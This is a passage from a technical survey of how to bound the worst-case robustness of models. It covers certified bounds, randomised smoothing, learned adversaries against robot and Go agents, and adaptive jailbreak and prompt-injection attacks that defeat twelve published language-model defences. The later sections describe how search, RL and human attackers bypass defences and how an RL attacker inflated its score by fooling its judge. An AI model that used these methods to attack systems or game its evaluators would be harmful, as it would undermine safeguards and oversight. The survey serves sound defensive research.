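When an exact answer is out of reach, a cheaper method may still prove that some pictures are safe. The share of pictures that the model labels correctly and that the method proves safe is the certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy. Together with an attack, it gives a bracket:

certified accuracy ≤ RA(ε) ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a certificate proves 45 of 100 pictures safe, and an attack leaves 62 correctly labelled. Then 38 pictures are not safe, 17 are unresolved, and the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 62%. A stronger attack might flip 12 of the 17, which would narrow the range to 45–50%. A tighter certificate might instead prove those 12 safe, which would narrow it to 57–62%. We can't tell from the original two numbers which outcome is more likely.

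A bracket also bounds how much any other attacker can overestimate robust accuracy. If an RL attacker leaves 70% accuracy on the same pictures, it overestimates by at least 8 points, because the first attack reached 62%, and by at most 25, because the certificate covers 45%. For another model with a certificate at 68%, an RL attacker that measured 70% would be within two points of the truth, regardless of how it searched.

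The exact results from Tjeng and colleagues show how much PGD and the certificate each contributed to five earlier gaps between PGD's figure and the certified bound. For the convolutional network at a budget of 0.1, the loose certificate accounted for 1.44 of the 1.71 points. At 0.4, it accounted for 13.51 of 23.27 points. The exact value was closer to PGD's figure in all five cases, but PGD's error still accounted for 11% to 42% of the gap, so neither figure nor their midpoint is a safe estimate.

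Tjeng and colleagues also narrowed the possible range of robust accuracy for a network with 500 hidden units, though they couldn't find the exact value. PGD and an earlier certificate had put it between 65.23% and 88.49%. The new solver proved more pictures safe, which raised the lower limit to 69.19%, and found more failures, which reduced the upper limit to 85.64%. Of the 10,000 test pictures, the earlier method had certified 372 on which the new solver ran out of time, and including these raises the lower limit to 72.91%.

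### Why certificates fall short

Certificates are fast to compute because they leave out some of what the network does. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) builds on interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two ranges as unrelated, so it allows anything from −2 to 2.

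Certified bounds are loosest on networks that weren't trained to be certified. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small digit networks with ordinary training, the best earlier certified bounds under the L∞ distance were less than half the true minimal distortion. The gap between the certified bound and the attack's result can therefore be wide on an undefended network even when the attack is nearly perfect. Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are also hard to certify, while certified training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

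Another kind of certificate limits how quickly the network's scores can change. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use layers that can turn or reflect a list of numbers but not lengthen it. If two pictures are an L2 distance of ε apart, their lists of scores are then at most ε apart. A change of that size can lower the true label's score and raise a rival's by ε/√2 each, which cuts the lead by √2·ε. The picture is therefore safe up to

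certified radius = lead / √2

A lead of 0.6, for example, guarantees the label up to a distance of 0.42.

On CIFAR-10, their best network without extra synthetic training pictures labels 81.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an L2 distance of 0.14, 57.2% at 0.28 and 42.5% at 0.42. The main results give no accuracy under attack, so the upper limit has to be the accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is 11, 24 and 39 points above the certified accuracies. Much of this gap may come from the certificate. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that such a bound allows for every change in the scores up to a certain size, including changes that no allowed picture can produce.

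Even a loose certificate can prove that one model is more robust than another. MadryLab's undefended ResNet-50 keeps at most 7.34% accuracy at a distance of 0.25. The network that Lai and colleagues trained keeps at least 57.2% at that distance, because its guarantee extends to 0.28. No future attack can reverse that order on these test pictures, so an RL attacker that ranked the two networks the other way would be wrong.

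### Randomised smoothing

Neither of these certificates is practical for a large language model. Randomised smoothing can work with a model of any size because it uses only the model's outputs. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the results. A small change to the input barely changes which copies are likely, so the average can't move far.

For pictures, the random alteration is usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the noisy copies of a picture get the true label with probability p, then for any picture within an L2 distance d that probability is at least

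Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and d = 0.2, the bound is Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 0.68. The bound is above one half, so the most common label stays the same. In practice p is estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not to the network inside it. An attack on the network alone therefore can't be combined with the guarantee to bracket the worst-case robustness of either one, even if both use the same images and the same budget.

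### A language-model study with both kinds of bound

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, sought upper and lower bounds on the robustness of defended language models. For the upper bounds, they ran a white-box search on three open models, adding 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to each of 50 harmful requests. They counted a response as robust if it contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. Other responses counted as not robust, whether or not they were harmful.

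Four defences without randomness kept between 0% and 2% robustness. One of them is a filter that blocks improbable text. When the researchers optimised the attack against undefended Vicuna-7B and then tried it on the filtered version, the filtered version still refused 98% of the requests. When they optimised the attack with the filter in place, it refused 0%, so the first test had overestimated robustness by 98 points. For another model behind this filter, raising the search limit from 100 to 500 steps also cut measured robustness, from 12% to under 1%.

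Three defences that randomly alter the input kept between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues think these figures are far too high, because 20 added tokens can change what a request means. Randomness hinders this search much as it hinders gradient attacks, and would also make an RL attacker's rewards vary from run to run.

The lower bounds come from certifying a detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. The detector scores many randomised copies of each request, and the system flags the request if the average score reaches a threshold. The certificate makes no assumption about how the detector works, because it is calculated for the detector that would do worst on the altered request among all those with the same average score p on the original.

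Chen and colleagues solve this as a knapsack problem in which each possible randomised copy is an item, and its weight is its probability under the original request. The packed items' weights must add up to p, and their total probability under the altered request must be as low as possible. The solution is to pack the items with the lowest ratio of altered-request probability to weight first. The packed items' total probability under the altered request is then the guaranteed average score on that request.

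The calculation is short if the defence hides each token with probability β. Suppose that the attacker has replaced d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the defence hides all of them, and the copy looks the same as one made from the original. Every other copy of the original shows at least one token that the attacker removed, so it has no cost. In the worst case, the detector's correct answers fall on those free copies first, and the guaranteed average is

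p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.995, the guarantee is 0.005 for two replaced tokens and nothing for three.

An average of 0.005 counts as a success only because Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, which means the system flags a request if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. At this threshold, a GPT-4o detector that uses random substitutions instead of hidden tokens is guaranteed to withstand 2.02 replaced tokens on average. That is close to a natural limit for short requests, because the researchers judged that replacing more than about 2.12 tokens on average could remove the harmful meaning.

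A second test imitates added suffixes. The system pads each request, leaves the first ten tokens unchanged, and randomises everything after them. With random substitutions, a Llama-3-8B detector has an average guarantee of 6.41 replaced tokens within the randomised region. The guarantee covers only substitutions, not insertions or deletions, so it doesn't establish that the detector withstands every six-token suffix.

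These averages depend heavily on the settings. The suffix test used β = 0.25. With hidden tokens, this limits even a perfect detector to a guarantee of seven, because 0.25⁸ is below the threshold. The measured average of 6.57 was close to that limit. Raising the threshold to 0.1 cut the average guarantee to zero in a check on six configurations from the first test. The researchers chose the low threshold using harmless prompts but didn't independently estimate how often it would flag harmless requests in general.

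The study's attack results and its certificate don't bound the same quantity from both sides. The attack results are counts of a chat model's refusals after 20 added tokens, while the certificate covers a detector's score after a few substitutions. Getting bounds on both sides would require attacking the same smoothed detector with the substitutions the certificate allows.

### Certified reward bounds for agents

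An agent that acts step by step can also have a certified bound. The agent's worst-case robustness is the lowest expected total reward that an allowed adversary can cause. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a guarantee against an adversary that alters what the agent observes. The adversary has a total L2 budget B for the episode and can divide it among the steps in any way. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims for a guarantee that also covers altered actions.

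The defence adds Gaussian noise to each observation. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes how to turn this into a bound on reward. The experimenter runs many noisy episodes without an attack and estimates the probability that the agent reaches each level of total reward. The smoothing formula, with B in place of d, lowers each probability, and summing over the levels gives a lower bound on the expected reward.

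Suppose an agent can earn 0, 100 or 200. Without an attack, it earns at least 100 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.80, so its expected reward is 95 + 80 = 175. If B equals σ, the formula gives lower bounds of about 0.74 and 0.44 on these probabilities under attack. Ignoring sampling error, no allowed adversary can therefore push the expected reward below about 118.

An RL attacker could supply an upper bound on the worst-case reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares the best adversary of a fixed agent to a minimal adversarial example, and approximates that adversary with a neural network trained by RL. If such an attacker cut the example agent's expected reward to 140, the true worst case would lie between 118 and 140, so 140 would overestimate it by at most 22.

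A brief literature search found no study that places an RL attacker in a bracket like this, but the search was too limited to show that none exists. Published attack results and certificates may be hard to combine because both must apply to the same smoothed agent and the same budget. For example, an attacker that can change each observation by an L2 distance of 0.1 has a total L2 budget of about 3.2 over 1,000 steps, so a certificate for a total budget of 0.2 gives no guarantee against it.

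## Successive learned adversaries against the same agents

A robot or a game-playing program acts over many steps, unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer to one picture. A false reading that does no harm now can lead the agent to a place where the next one does a lot of harm. An attacker therefore has to plan ahead, which reinforcement learning is designed to do. Since 2020, researchers have attacked the same simulated robots with one method after another, so the newer results show how much the older methods missed.

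### An adversary that falsifies observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step of an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary that replaces the state the agent observes with another from the perturbation set B(s).

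The agent picks its action from the false observation, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. For example, falsifying a car's GPS reading makes the car steer as if it were somewhere else, but doesn't change where it actually is. The adversary may falsify the observation at every step. In most experiments B(s) is an L∞ ball, so each sensor reading can be wrong by up to ε.

### Why the best adversary solves an RL problem

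For the adversary, a fixed agent is part of the environment. The adversary's action is the false observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's response and the environment's rules determine the next state. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best policy is the best possible adversary. Zhang and colleagues penalize every observation outside B(s) heavily enough that the best policy never chooses one.

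Let V(s) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s under the best adversary. With a finite number of states, V satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the states that follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here ŝ is the false observation, π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes ŝ, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the world then moves from s to s′. The false observation affects only the agent's choice of action, whose consequences still depend on the true state. Anyone who knows all these quantities can compute V by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Discounting makes the values converge, as it does in Q-learning with a table. The result also shows that some deterministic adversary is optimal.

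In a three-state example from the same paper, the agent chooses between two actions. Only the second earns a point in state 1, and only the first earns a point in states 2 and 3. An agent that always chooses correctly has a discounted reward of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose an adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent always chooses wrongly and earns nothing. An agent that flips a coin earns 50 on average with or without the adversary, because its choice doesn't depend on what it observes.

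*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses a small grid world as another illustration. The agent earns a point at a target, which ends the game, and loses a point whenever it enters a trap. The adversary can make the agent observe a neighbouring square instead of its own. Without the adversary, the agent easily reaches the target. Under the best adversary, it enters a trap repeatedly. The paper gives the agent's total reward as −∞. This must be the undiscounted sum, because with the stated discount factor of 0.9 the total cannot fall below −10.

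The grid agent uses an exact table instead of a neural network, so network errors can't explain its failure. Its route is fragile because it depends on knowing exactly which square it is in. A policy with memory, computed against this adversary while the adversary was held fixed, earned almost the full reward. A new adversary trained against that policy might lower its reward further.

### The value of planning

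Suppose one false reading makes a robot lose 3 points immediately and has no later effect. Another causes no immediate loss but leads the robot to a ledge, where a second false reading makes it lose 10 points. With γ = 0.9, the plan that uses the ledge causes a discounted loss of 9 points, three times as much as the other.

An attack that relies on the agent's ordinary value estimates would miss this plan, because an undisturbed robot would pass the ledge safely. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary estimates capture only the effect of altering one observation. To capture the effect of the whole sequence, the attacker needs values that assume the attack will continue.

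### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a good reason to use RL as the search method. The adversary can choose any allowed observation, so its available actions include the worst case. Apart from discounting, its reward is also the quantity the experimenter wants to minimise. And a single policy can be the best from every state, so training for a good average needn't weaken the attack from any particular state.

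The theorem doesn't show that a particular trained network is the best adversary. A robot's sensor readings vary continuously, so no table can hold every state, and general convergence guarantees don't cover a neural network trained for a limited time. For this reason, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* puts "optimal" in quotation marks when it refers to the trained attack. Its appendix, however, claims that the strongest of hundreds of adversaries "determines the true robustness of an agent". Later attacks on the same agents contradict this claim.

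The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy has no memory. If the agent has memory, its adversary may need to know the agent's past observations as well as the true state. In their experiments on such agents, the researchers gave the adversary memory too.

### From heuristics to PA-AD

The early attacks choose each false observation separately. Maximal action difference, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, searches for the allowed observation that changes the agent's action the most, regardless of whether the new action is worse.

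Robust Sarsa, from the same paper, does estimate how bad each action is. It first records the fixed agent acting without an attack, then trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the agent's return after each action. For a recorded step from s to s′, with reward r and next action a′, the training error is

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first term makes the predictions agree with the rewards. The second, weighted by λ, stops Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since such jumps would give the attack a misleading direction. The attack then follows gradients to an allowed observation that makes the agent choose an action with a low predicted return. Robust Sarsa learns its values by RL, but those values describe an agent that is not under attack, so the attack has the weakness shown in the ledge example.

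The learned adversary of 2021 applies the theorem directly. A policy network receives the true state and outputs a change to each reading, which the program clips to the allowed range. PPO trains the network on the negative of the agent's reward. The attack requires running the agent but doesn't use its weights. The researchers trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the lowest reward. For Robust Sarsa, they trained 30 value networks per agent.

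*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes PA-AD, an attack with two components. The "director", trained by RL, chooses a direction in which to push the agent's behaviour. The "actor", which isn't trained, uses the agent's weights to search for the allowed observation that pushes the behaviour furthest in that direction. In a video game with 18 possible actions, the director can just select a target action, whereas the earlier learned adversary has to produce a whole altered image.

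Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal adversary always pushes as far as possible, so limiting the director to choosing directions doesn't rule out an optimal attack. A perfectly trained director with a perfect actor would therefore be an optimal adversary. But the proof covers only finite problems, and in practice the actor's search is approximate.

### The same defended agents under each attack

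The tests use four simulated robots, Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant, each with between 11 and 111 sensor readings. The 2021 paper and the PA-AD paper both include two defences, SA-PPO and ATLA. SA-PPO penalises an agent during training if small changes to its observations alter its actions. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an adversary. The ATLA agents in the table also have memory and a penalty like SA-PPO's. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that alternating training needs twice as many interactions with the environment.

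The two papers report the same rewards for the earlier attacks, so each row appears to describe a single trained agent. The values are average rewards over 50 episodes:

| Robot and defence | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
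| Walker, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

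Like measured robust accuracy, each of these rewards is an upper bound on the worst case, apart from sampling error, so if a later attack lowers the reward, the earlier result was too high by at least that much. PA-AD reduced the reward below the lowest from any earlier attack for all eight agents. The ATLA-trained Walker kept 84% of its normal reward under the most damaging earlier attack but only 32% under PA-AD. For the ATLA-trained Ant, the share fell from 70% to 4%.

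The ranking of the two defences was more stable. ATLA did better than SA-PPO on all four robots under both the best earlier attack and PA-AD, but its lead on HalfCheetah shrank from 1,778 points to 64, which is well within the sampling error.

The earlier attacks also made a defence look more effective than it was. Under the earlier learned adversary, an undefended Walker earned 1,086 and the SA-PPO version earned 2,908, an apparent gain of 1,822 points. Under PA-AD they earned 804 and 1,042, a gain of only 238.

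Sun and colleagues also rate each agent by its average reward across five attacks, from random noise to PA-AD. This is a poor measure of the worst case, because weak attacks raise the average. On Walker, SA-PPO has the higher average (3,259 against 3,178), but ATLA has the higher minimum (1,224 against 1,042).

### Newer attacks that do worse

If a trained adversary were optimal, no other attack within the same limits could do better. Robust Sarsa outperformed the learned adversary on five of the 28 agents in the 2021 paper's full results. Chance may explain some of these gaps, since each average comes from only 50 episodes. On the ATLA-trained Walker, however, the gap was 424 points, more than twice its standard error. PA-AD later lowered that agent's reward by another 2,015 points.

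PA-AD doesn't always find the worst case either. An undefended HalfCheetah agent earned −356 under PA-AD and −660 under the older learned adversary. The difference was larger for a Hopper agent that Sun and colleagues had trained in alternation with a PA-AD attacker. It earned 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under the older attack. Because the agent had trained against PA-AD, its score under that attack overstated its robustness by about 1,000 points. As with image classifiers, the best estimate comes from running every attack and keeping the lowest result.

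Choosing the lowest of many noisy averages causes a small error in the other direction. Suppose 200 adversaries are equally strong and rewards have a standard deviation of 800 between episodes. A 50-episode average then has a standard error of about 113, and the lowest of 200 such averages is typically about 300 points too low. Running the selected adversary again on new episodes removes this bias.

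### Where the learned adversary barely worked

The learned adversary failed most clearly on Atari video games, where the agent observes an image of the screen. Sun and colleagues trained it and PA-AD for the same number of steps against 13 undefended agents. The learned adversary did about as well as random noise against every agent.

In Pong, one agent scored 21 without an attack, 20 under the learned adversary, −10 under a simple gradient attack that only tries to stop the agent from choosing its preferred action, and −21 under PA-AD. The learned adversary lowered the score by far the least, although it was the only one of the three attacks trained directly on the theorem's problem. The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, so PA-AD reached this agent's exact worst case. The learned adversary's result overestimated the agent's worst-case score by 41 points out of a possible 42.

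The Pong attack changed each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a twentieth of one brightness step. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the result applies to an adversary who can alter the numbers inside the agent's software. Someone who can only alter the picture on a screen would need to make larger changes.

### When a lower reward doesn't reveal an overestimate

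Results from different papers may not describe the same agent or the same attack. Sun and colleagues report that their PA-AD-trained HalfCheetah agent earned 6,215 under random noise of up to 0.15. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) lists the same agent with the same unattacked reward, 6,289, but with only 3,414 under random noise of the same size. Random noise would then be more damaging than the PA-AD attack, under which Sun and colleagues' agent earned 3,840. Belaire and colleagues take their result as evidence that this kind of training protects only against the adversary used in training. A difference in the noise, the network or the software seems at least as likely an explanation.

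Results for Robust Sarsa conflict in a similar way. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported a reward of 2,168 for an SA-PPO Walker agent under this attack, while the 2021 paper gives 3,808. The agent is probably the same, because its unattacked reward and spread match after rounding. The 2020 result is also lower than the 2,908 that the learned adversary achieved in 2021. If the agent is the same, part of the learned adversary's apparent advantage on it comes from a weaker run of Robust Sarsa in the 2021 paper.

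### Later attacks and other objectives

PA-AD and the learned adversary have remained the standard RL attacks on observations. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) names both in its review of them. It also cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz, which found that the best-defended Atari agents were still vulnerable to changes along directions that don't depend on the agent's policy. An attack can therefore expose weaknesses in a defended agent without being trained against it.

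Not all later work aims to find a lower reward. Nakanishi and colleagues propose an adversary that draws several readings from a realistic noise distribution and favours the more harmful ones. This is useful for testing against faulty sensors, but it is less informative about an attacker who can choose any reading in the perturbation set.

Minimising reward may also be the wrong objective for an attacker. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied agents that must keep a separate cost, such as collisions, below a limit. They found that attacks designed to reduce reward didn't always make these agents unsafe, so they also tested attacks that maximise cost and attacks that maximise reward.

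Raising an agent's reward can be dangerous because the safety limit makes the agent give up some reward. For instance, if a car earns more by arriving sooner, an adversary can increase its reward by making it drive too fast. Any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must break the limit, since otherwise it would be the best safe policy. An adversary that minimised reward perfectly could therefore still miss the worst violation of the limit.

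### Opponents in simulated games and Go

An opponent in a game has a different threat model. The target observes the true state of the game, and according to the 2021 paper, the opponent changes those observations by acting in the environment. The opponent is limited by the rules of the game rather than by a radius ε, so a win rate against it can't be compared with a loss of reward under altered observations. Finding the best opponent for a fixed target is still an RL problem, though, because the target's moves are part of the opponent's environment.

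In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The opponents learned to win reliably with less than 3% as many training steps as their targets. They won without playing well. In a game where one robot must get past another, the opponent fell to the ground, and the target stumbled although nothing was in its way. Retraining the target protected it from that opponent, but a newly trained opponent could still beat it.

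Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach against the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. Training the attacker took roughly a seventh of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker could consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves. The attacker's main strategy is to lead KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring.

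This attacker's wins against KataGo are surprising because it is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Nothing in KataGo's ordinary matches against strong players had suggested that such a weak opponent could win so often. Losing to some opponent is not surprising in itself, since a perfect player would also beat KataGo whenever the starting position allowed it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One trained KataGo on hand-built positions that exposed the known weakness, another alternated between training attackers and retraining the program, and the third replaced the network with a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the capture of a ring, so the defences had blocked particular versions of the strategy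 without removing the underlying weakness.

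## Re-evaluations of language-model defences by trained, search-based and human attackers

Defences for language models, like those for simulated robots and Go programs, often stop the attacks that their developers tried and then fail against newer ones. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model working for one person follows instructions that someone else planted in an email, web page or other document it reads.

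### Defining a change and a failure

Distance is a simple, if imperfect, way to define the perturbation set for images, but text has no equally useful measure. Willison (2026) describes a study in which researchers reworded injected text without changing its meaning to a human reader, which cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%. Two texts that a person would treat as equivalent can therefore differ greatly in how often they succeed as attacks.

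Some experimenters let the attacker add only a short suffix to a request. Even a 20-token suffix allows 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Others let the attacker rewrite the whole request. A low success rate with short suffixes doesn't imply a low success rate with free rewriting, so results from the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable.

Text also lacks a white-box attack as dependable as PGD is for images, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. An experimenter who wants to know how much an RL attacker has missed therefore has no strong, low-compute attack to compare it with.

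Failures are also harder to recognise. In a prompt injection test, a program can often check whether the model took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. A jailbreak test needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether a response is harmful. The target's responses are also partly random. If an input causes a harmful response 2% of the time, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

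### Twelve defences under new attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Three change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three retrain the model on known attacks, four add a filter to detect attacks, and two run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

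The researchers used four families of attacker: gradient methods, RL, search and people. Their RL attacker is a language model that proposes an attack, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for a total of five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each test case. The researchers trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. The attacker also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence, so it can adapt its attacks to that defence.

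The RL attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a defensive prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. It succeeded in every case tested against both Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to disrupt its own harmful responses, and StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Against Data Sentinel, one of the hidden tests, it made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

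If the successes are genuine, the RPO result is within two points of the worst case on those requests, and the Circuit Breakers result equals it.

The results don't, however, show that RL was the best choice of attack. RPO is the only defence on which the researchers report both RL and another automated method, and the gradient attack did almost as well, with 96%. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work, using RL on four and search on the other eight, so the study doesn't show how RL would have done on those eight.

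The search attack keeps a pool of attack texts, has a language model improve some of them, and tests the new versions, using up to 800 queries per case. The next table shows its success on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools. The fixed attack is a text that comes with the benchmark, and the two base models are Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
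|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack makes every version of GPT-5 Mini look perfectly robust, including the one with no defence. It therefore overestimates robustness by 47 to 81 points and can't be used to rank the defences.

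The headline attack success rate of 90% doesn't hold for every model, since the rate stayed below that for every defence tested on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to raise these rates, which is plausible but untested. They also found that a search usually stops improving after 100 to 200 queries. Continuing the same run is therefore unlikely to find most of the remaining defence failures, although a fresh run might.

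The ranking of the defences also depends on the base model. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model won't follow instructions in it, made almost no difference on Gemini but had the lowest attack success rate of any defence on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much.

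An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request to see whether it still takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the base model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% when it had the paper and the code.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, people and the search attack faced the same combination of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

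Since people broke all 29 scenarios, the true worst-case robustness on this set is zero. The search's estimate of 31% was therefore 31 points too high. An automated attacker with very high success rates elsewhere can still miss nearly a third of the failures that people find. The researchers didn't run the RL attacker on these scenarios, so this comparison doesn't measure its performance.

The comparison sets the combined efforts of many people against a single search run per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so restarts could help considerably. If each new run had a 20% chance of succeeding in a scenario that the first run missed, ten more runs would have an 89%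 chance of at least one success.

Pooling is the right way to measure the worst case, but testing whether people are better attackers than search would require giving both the same number of independent tries.

The competition also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of robustness. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded, compared with 28.8% without the defence. The higher share may not mean that Spotlighting made the model weaker, because participants won money for the shortest successful attack, so someone who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Differences in who entered each challenge would also affect the percentages.

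### Errors by the judge

A successful attack on an image classifier is easy to confirm, but when a language model judges the outcome, an apparent success may be the judge's mistake. Let s be the share of responses that are really harmful, m the share of harmful responses that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly calls harmful. Then

measured success = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

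With s = 10%, m = 10% and f = 5%, the measured rate is 13.5%. Repeated attempts make this modest error much worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response and the judge wrongly flags one response in a hundred. If the errors are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

An attacker trained on the judge's scores is rewarded for causing these errors. Nasr and colleagues warn that judges are also machine-learning models and that the same kinds of attack can fool them. In their tests on StruQ, the RL attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

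Such errors make a model look less robust than it is, so the attack's result is no longer an upper limit on robustness.

The same flaw can also hide real failures. When an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the judge, training does little to steer it towards real failures. If a researcher later reads the responses and discards the false successes, few successes may remain, and the target model looks robust. This manual check can't recover the failures that the attacker would have found with a better reward.

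### A reward that matches the failure

Even with a perfect judge, an attack may optimize the wrong objective. Many automated jailbreaks try to make the model begin its response with a fixed phrase of agreement. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attack raised the probability of that phrase above 60%, which counts as progress under the attack's objective, but the model then completed the response harmlessly.

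Their alternative is to choose the prompt x that maximises the expected harm:

J(x) = Σ P(y | x) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible responses y. P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and R(y) is the judge's harm score, from 0 to 1. If the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, J(x) is the probability of a harmful response.

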